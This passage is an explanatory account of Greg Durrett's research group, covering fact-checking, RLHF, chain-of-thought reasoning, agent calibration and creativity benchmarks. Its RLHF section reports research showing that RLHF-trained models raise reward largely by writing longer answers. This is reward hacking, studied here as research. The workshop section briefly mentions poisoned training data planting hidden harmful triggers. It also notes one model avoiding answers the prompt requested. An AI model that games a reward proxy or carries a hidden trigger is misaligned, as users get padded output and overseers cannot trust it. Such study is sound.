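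Many fact-checking systems first split a sentence into separate facts and check each one, much as Goyal's first model checked separate dependencies. Splitting raised GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's score by 1.4 points. Without splitting, however, MiniCheck rates each sentence as a whole and, unlike Goyal's model, does not show which part is wrong.

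Coreference, which Durrett had studied earlier in his career, also mattered less than expected. A sentence that begins with "he" is hard to check on its own, so the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite claims to make sense out of context. This changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset tested, but GPT-4's accuracy stayed the same and MiniCheck's fell slightly. Tang and colleagues suspect that models can often infer what a pronoun refers to from the document. They still expect rewriting to help when a system has to search for the right document first.

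The team later published a public ranking for LLM-AggreFact, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which added an eleventh dataset. A larger MiniCheck model, with 7 billion parameters, ranked first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT-4 models of the time. Bespoke Labs, a company Durrett has advised since June 2024, had built the model using its own unpublished method for preparing training data. Tang finished the PhD in 2026 and joined Google Research.

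### Longer answers and higher rewards

While MiniCheck tests what a model has written, a study led by Prasann Singhal, then an undergraduate, dealt with how models learn what to write. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make an LLM more helpful. They start with a model that has already learned from example answers. Next, they collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x, y)$. The scores are meant to predict people's choices:

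$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2)$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. Finally, the LLM writes many answers and adjusts itself to earn higher scores. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which here maximizes

$$R(x, y) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi^{\text{RL}} \,\|\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

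The second term is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, move away from those of the starting model, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

Researchers had noticed that models write longer answers after RLHF, but had mostly treated the added length as a side effect. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model was instructed to write both the better and the worse replies.

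Their method was to sort answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compare rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose that short answers always earn 0 and long ones always earn 1. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8, though no answer is better than others of its length. The comparison within groups would show a gain of zero. The results for the real models were as follows:

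| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. A second run with a stronger penalty $\lambda$ kept the lengths closer together, and still only 15.1% of the gain was not due to length. Stack differed, probably because its answers were already near the maximum length.

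Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from growing longer. Tripling $\lambda$ cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the reward fell too. Penalizing length, or leaving long answers out of training, often kept the model from improving its reward at all. None of their changes to the PPO stage kept answers as short as they were at the start.

The problem came mostly from the reward models. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the recorded preferences only 56% to 63% of the time, so the preferences are only mildly biased toward length. Yet the correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72. When the researchers tracked individual examples during training, they found that the reward models learned little from most pairs. Most of the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer answer.

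Balancing the preference data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones worked very well on Stack. Answers shrank to 148 tokens, and a simulated panel of judges preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation with length.

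In the most striking experiment, they threw out the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer of the target length $L$ earns 1, and an answer half that long earns 0.5. The simulated judges were OpenAI models with various prompts. They compared the results with answers from the starting model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

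| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with length as the reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. The judges may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than the length reward did and won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying from the starting model prevents padding and repetition, so the model lengthens its answers by writing more descriptively. Without the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD dropped to 53% and 51%.

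The experiments show that a higher win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value. They covered small models and public preference data, so they can't show how much length mattered in the commercial chatbots of the time. The 2024 Conference on Language Modeling accepted 299 papers and selected the paper as one of 22 oral spotlights. Singhal won a Computing Research Association award for undergraduate researchers, graduated in 2025 and began a PhD at Berkeley.

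### When a chain of thought helps

Zayne Sprague had worked with Kaj Bostrom on deduction in natural language, and received a master's degree from UT in 2023. Sprague's next project was *MuSR* (Sprague, Ye and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 756 problems that require both common sense and several steps of reasoning. The problems are murder mysteries, stories about where a person would look for an object, and puzzles about assigning people to tasks. For each mystery, a program first determines who has a means, a motive and an opportunity. GPT-4 then turns these facts into indirect clues and writes a story of about 1,000 words around them.

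GPT-4 could not reliably solve the mysteries it had helped write. It solved 64.8% without being asked for a chain of thought and almost the same share, 65.6%, when asked for one. With a description of the right strategy, it solved 80.4%. The majority answer of three human readers was correct 94.1% of the time.

This conflicted with the common view that writing out the reasoning helps with nearly any hard question. Sprague, Yin and colleagues tested that view in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024). They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with a direct answer, with 1,218 comparisons in all. Using a chain of thought raised average performance by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

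Published comparisons vary in quality, so the team also ran its own, with 14 models and 20 datasets. The largest gains were again in mathematics, reaching 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Questions about common sense, language and reading comprehension showed little or no benefit. On 13 datasets outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, the improvement was statistically significant in 59 of 182 pairings of model and dataset. Nearly half of those 59 came from MMLU and its harder successor, collections of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, including mathematics.

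The researchers identified the mathematical questions in these collections by checking whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. Questions with an equals sign in either place accounted for as much as 95% of the gain on MMLU. There were exceptions to the overall pattern. Six of the 14 models improved significantly on MuSR, and ten did on StrategyQA, whose questions require several simple steps.

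To find out why the gains were concentrated this way, Sprague and colleagues split problem-solving into planning and execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney counts 48 people and Kelly says this is 20% too high. Planning means writing the equation $1.2x = 48$, and execution means solving it to get $x = 40$. The team had models write a plan as a Python program or a set of logical statements, then compared three ways of carrying it out: answering at once, working through it in words, or passing it to a Python interpreter or theorem prover. For logic problems, the last method used Ye's SatLM.

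Planning accounted for some of the benefit of chain of thought, but most of it, especially in mathematics, came from working through the steps, which outside software usually did better. Sprague and colleagues call a chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software. Writing out the steps adds little on other tasks, such as commonsense questions, because they give a model little to calculate or keep track of.

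### What reasoning training has changed

Sprague and colleagues prompted the models in that study to write out their reasoning. They argued that progress on other tasks would need new methods, including models with more training in this kind of reasoning. That same month, OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), o1 scored 83.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o.

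Training of this kind can also help outside mathematics. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained to reason in writing with models trained to answer directly. When trained on general-purpose data, the reasoning models did better overall, though the largest gains were on mathematical and open-ended tasks. When trained only on mathematical data, smaller reasoning models fell well behind on general questions.

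In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested models on several of the datasets where Sprague and colleagues had found little benefit from chain of thought. They asked each model for an answer before and after its chain of thought. Two models trained by reinforcement learning changed their answers in 24% of cases, about as often as ordinary models (25%), but their changes were more likely to correct a mistake. Smaller models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model changed their answers in 65% of cases. These smaller models relied on chain of thought to reach an accuracy that ordinary models often matched without it.

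Results on social and everyday reasoning are still mixed. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests whether models can work out what other people believe or want. Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on one benchmark, but worse in every pairing on a second and in most pairings on a third. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports near-perfect scores where everyday reasoning follows textbook logic and much lower scores where the two differ. For example, people who hear that some guests left usually infer that others stayed, which does not follow in formal logic. The 2024 study understates what written reasoning can do after suitable training, but the contrast it found between formal problems and less formal ones has not disappeared.

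Sprague stayed with the lab when it moved, and by early 2026 Sprague's website gave the position as PhD student at NYU under Durrett.

### Honors and outside roles

Durrett received a Sloan Research Fellowship, an award for early-career scientists, in February 2023, and UT promoted him to associate professor that September. In January 2024, he was elected to the board of NAACL, the North American chapter of the main professional association for NLP, and he served on the best paper committee for its 2025 conference.

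At EMNLP in November 2024, he shared an outstanding paper award with Yating Wu, Ritika Mangla, Alexandros Dimakis and Junyi Jessy Li. Their paper continued his work with Li on the questions that occur to curious readers, and described a way to predict which ones a text most needs to answer. MiniCheck appeared at the same conference.

Some of his new projects were in medicine and astronomy. Since July 2023, he has worked on a project led by Yifan Peng to develop a system that fills in and summarizes patient referrals. In October 2024, he became a co-investigator in the NSF-Simons AI Institute for Cosmic Origins, a five-year program led by Stella Offner.

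In February and March 2025, Durrett gave talks at the University of Chicago, Penn, Yale and NYU, among other places. On his homepage, he argues that LLMs still fall short in demanding work such as medicine, scientific discovery and law. He says his group responds by training models to do new things, adding to them to make them more reliable, and assessing their output to find where they fail.

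## The move to New York University and current work, 2025–2026

Durrett moved to New York University in the fall of 2025. He is an associate professor in both the Courant Institute's computer science department and the Center for Data Science, and he leads the TAUR Lab there. That September, NYU Courant's *Welcome Courant's Newest Faculty Members (AY 2025-26)* (2025) introduced him as one of nine new faculty members and stated his aim to "understand and improve textual reasoning in LLMs".

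UT's computer science department still has a page listing him as an adjunct associate professor, but the biography on it is years out of date. It lists him as an assistant professor, a rank he left in 2023, and includes coreference and entity linking among his current interests. The NYU Center for Data Science's more recent description includes "problems that defy LLM scaling" among his group's interests.

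### The Columbia talk

Durrett explained what he meant by such problems in a talk, *LLM Reasoning Beyond Scaling*, at Columbia University on April 10, 2026. According to the abstract, LLM agents can already write and debug complex code, solve competition-level mathematics problems and review research literature in depth. He credited these abilities to more data at each stage of training. Models acquire knowledge from vast amounts of text, learn to reason in words from worked examples, and refine that reasoning through reinforcement learning. He expected scaling to bring further successes.

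In February 2025, Durrett spoke at the University of Chicago. UChicago Computer Science's abstract for the talk, *Specializing LLMs for Reliability*, concentrates on invented facts, wrong deductions and confirmation bias. By the time he spoke at Columbia, his emphasis had changed. He discussed two problems that he thought scaling alone had not solved: deciding whether an action is worth its cost, and finding original connections between ideas. His students had been working on both, and on what a model needs to learn before reinforcement learning can help it.

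### Teaching a model to check its work

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, which strengthens the habits that produce them. If a model rarely checks its work or starts again after a mistake, training has few examples of these habits to strengthen. Developers often address this by having the model imitate a stronger one. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead trained the model on its own attempts.

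The model first makes 64 attempts at each question, and a program checks them against the known answer. The model then writes comments judging each attempt, and the researchers keep only the comments whose verdict is correct. Finally, they string several attempts together, always ending with a correct one. They put each comment after its attempt and link the attempts with phrases like "Let me reconsider".

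If the task is to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9, part of the text might contain the attempt 9 × 3 − 5 = 22, a comment that this misses the target, and then 3 × 5 + 9 = 24. It reads as if the model had corrected a mistake, although it made the two attempts independently. The model trains on many such texts before reinforcement learning begins.

This kind of number puzzle, called Countdown, was the main test. The models trained on puzzles with three numbers and then had to solve puzzles with four to six. The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The last column averages the results on six kinds of task, including the harder puzzles, multiplication and commonsense questions. R1 is the stronger model that supplied the examples to imitate.

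| Training | Harder puzzles | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 27.3% |
| SkillFactory examples only | 2.8% | 25.5% |
| R1 examples only | 11.7% | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 15.8% | 31.9% |
| R1 examples, then reinforcement learning | 21.2% | 35.9% |
| SkillFactory examples, then reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 35.7% |

The SkillFactory examples had almost no effect on their own, but they were the best preparation for the harder puzzles. The full method scored 9.3 points higher than reinforcement learning alone on those puzzles and 10.6 points higher on multiplication, but 1.8 points lower on commonsense questions. This fits the lab's earlier finding that a chain of thought helps mostly with calculation.

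The model's checks were also better at catching wrong answers than at recognizing right ones. On three-digit multiplication, which it was not trained on, the checks had an F1 score of 0.81 for wrong answers and 0.35 for right ones.

In a second experiment, Sprague and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on more varied questions and gave it harder tests in mathematics and science. It averaged 42.1% with 1,000 SkillFactory examples, compared with 38.0% with reinforcement learning alone. Imitating QwQ, a stronger model, gave 33.5% with 1,000 examples and 42.5% with 10,000. SkillFactory did not improve with more examples. The researchers believe that their method teaches habits, which a model learns early, while imitating a stronger model also teaches knowledge and strategies.

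The NYU Center for Data Science newsletter *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) described the original problem more strongly, saying that "no amount of reinforcement learning" will teach these habits to a model that lacks them. The experiments show only that a limited amount of reinforcement learning worked better after this preparation, in models with at most 7 billion parameters.

### Weighing the cost of an action

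An LLM agent can search for documents, run code or take other actions before it answers. Each action takes time and money, so the agent needs a way to decide when to stop. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tried giving the agent an estimate of its chances of success. Wenxuan Ding led the work.

In one task, the agent gets a factual question and can answer from memory or search first. A correct answer earns 1 without a search and $\gamma$ with one, where $\gamma$ is a number below 1. If $p_{\text{memory}}$ is the chance of being right from memory and $p_{\text{search}}$ is the chance after a search, then searching is worthwhile when

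$$\gamma \, p_{\text{search}} \geq p_{\text{memory}}$$

Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of answering correctly from memory and a 60% chance after a search. If $\gamma$ is 0.65, searching has an expected reward of 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39, which is higher than the 0.30 for answering from memory. If searching is discounted more heavily, with $\gamma$ at 0.4, its expected reward falls to 0.24, so the agent should answer at once.

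The chances are hard to estimate. Ding and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, how confident it was about each question. Its expected calibration error, the measure Desai and Durrett had used in 2020, was 61.8 percentage points. They then used other questions to learn how the model's stated confidence related to its actual accuracy. Correcting for this reduced the error to 2.9 points, and they put the corrected confidence in the agent's prompt.

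They also tested the idea on a simple game in which one of three boxes contains a prize, and the agent can pay to look inside a box or commit to one. The agent followed the best strategy in 94% of games when the prompt gave the probability for each box, and in 23% when it did not. That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could work out the best strategy without the probabilities. A more informative result is that the same model followed the best strategy in only 20% of games when it had the probabilities but did not reason in writing, so it needed both.

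The gains were small on the two more realistic tasks. The average reward on factual questions rose from 0.283 to 0.293. In the other task, the agent had to write code to load a data file without knowing its format. It could run the code immediately or test its assumptions first. A small separate model estimated the likely format from the filename, and adding these estimates to reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.259 to 0.268.

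The agent's behavior changed more than its rewards did. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it always tested an assumption before running any code, even when the penalty for a test was larger than the penalty for a run. With the estimates, it adjusted its approach to the penalties.

### Scoring creative connections

The second problem in the Columbia talk was associative creativity, the ability to find new and meaningful connections between concepts. Manya Wadhwa led the development of a benchmark for it. *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes 931 questions about people, genes and chemical compounds. One asks what connects the racing driver Sebastian Vettel with someone who has been a partner of Kelly Piquet. A possible answer is that Vettel drove for the Toro Rosso team, as did Max Verstappen, Piquet's partner. The model has to find as many strong and varied chains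 like this as it can.

Each link gets a score from 1 to 5, which is higher when fewer people or things share the relation. Being citizens of the same large country is a weak link, while being someone's stepfather is a strong one. The quality of a chain, $f$, is the score of its weakest link, or zero if any link is false. The score for a whole set of chains is

$$s = \sum_i \beta^{\,i-1} f_i \, d_i$$

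where $d_i$ measures how different chain $i$ is from the most similar chain before it, from 0 to 1. The first chain has a $d$ of 1. The number $\beta$ represents a reader's patience with a long list, and the scoring program puts the chains in an order that favors the model.

For example, if a chain of quality 4 is followed by one of quality 3, with a difference of 0.5 between them and a patience of 0.9, the score is 4 + 0.9 × 3 × 0.5 = 5.35. If the second chain only reworded the first, it would add almost nothing to the score.

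An LLM judges how specific each link is and whether it is true. One of the researchers checked 346 links by searching the web, and the judge caught 94% of the false ones but accepted only 77% of the true ones. Some of its errors involved obscure people and things, which is a problem because the benchmark rewards unusual connections. Two of the researchers also rated the overall creativity of the answers to 105 questions. The correlation between their average ratings and the scores was 0.55, so the formula only partly reflects their idea of creativity.

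GPT-5.5 came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Some other advanced models did badly for reasons that may have little to do with creativity. Gemini 3.1 Pro came last, partly because it tended to avoid answers that might be false, even though the prompt asked for them. Claude Opus 4.7 did not reason long enough to produce many chains.

A larger reasoning budget helped GPT-5-mini considerably but made little or no difference to gpt-oss-120b. Telling models to be creative had almost no effect. Asking the same question several times worked best, though it used much more computing power. Different models mostly found similar chains, with a few striking exceptions that only one model found.

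Researchers disagree about how much association tests reveal about creativity. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) introduces another such test, PACE, on which the best LLMs matched the general public but not professionals. It also reports that PACE scores agree fairly well with a public ranking of models' creative writing. However, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) argues that nobody has established that tests based on distance in meaning, including PACE, predict creativity in real-world tasks. Similarly, CREATE scores may not predict success at generating scientific ideas, since Wadhwa and colleagues compared them with people's ratings of the same trivia-like connections.

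### How the argument about scaling holds up

The lab's experiments only partly support Durrett's argument. *Calibrate-Then-Act* tested a single small model, and a much larger one might judge its own chances well enough without help. Leading commercial models ranked highest in CREATE, as one would expect if scaling improves creativity too. But extra reasoning did not reliably produce better connections, and ordinary reinforcement learning taught the file-loading agent a fixed routine when it should have been weighing trade-offs.

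By the autumn of 2026, AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations. These proofs are strong evidence against a general limit on LLMs' originality, but Durrett's claim was narrower. He expected more successes from scaling, and mathematics suits the training he described because a computer can check a proof and reward the model for it. An idea for a biology experiment cannot be checked this way until someone runs the experiment. The proofs therefore do not show how well models choose among ideas that are slow or expensive to test.

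### Astronomy and research tools

The lab has also tested LLMs on routine scientific work. *AstroVisBench* (Joseph, Husain et al., 2025) tests whether models can write code to process astronomical data and plot the results. Its 864 tasks come from 110 notebooks that two astronomy organizations had prepared as tutorials and examples. Sebastian Joseph led the project, which was part of the Cosmic Origins institute's work.

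In May 2025, the best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced an error-free plot in 15.7% of the plotting tasks, and its code crashed in another 20.1%. Astronomers who reviewed a sample of the models' plots noticed that the plots often broke the field's conventions, such as the order of values on an axis. Developers have since replaced all eight models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

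More recently, the TAUR Lab has been building its own research tools. It lists Sprague's Research Assistant Coding Agents (April 2026) and an August 2026 blog post by Ding about how the software around an agent evolves.

### The NSF workshop on safe AI

While still at UT, Durrett was one of four discussion leads at a National Science Foundation workshop on AI safety, held at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. The workshop brought together researchers from an NSF program on the safety of autonomous systems and specialists from other fields. The organizers considered factuality and logical reasoning critical to safety, so they invited NLP researchers. Durrett had worked on both topics for years.

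The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) mainly recommends making safety a primary goal in the design of learning systems, alongside accuracy. The report also argues for government-funded academic research, on the grounds that companies give safety lower priority because it is hard to make money from. It recommends that specialists in machine learning theory, large AI models, formal verification and human-AI interaction work together.

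The participants discussed how to define safety, design for it, analyze it and defend systems against attacks. They agreed that the meaning of safety depends on the setting, and could be no collisions for an aircraft or no invented facts for a chatbot. They wanted more precise ways to state safety requirements, along with realistic benchmarks. For agents, they suggested using formal verification to keep behavior within specified limits. They also called for more research on poisoned training data, which could give a robot or an agent a hidden trigger for harmful behavior.

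The report does not specify which discussion Durrett led, and it attributes the conclusions to the groups rather than to individuals. Neither the report nor the abstract of his Columbia talk gives his personal views on catastrophic AI risk or regulation, and his technical papers are no basis for guessing them.
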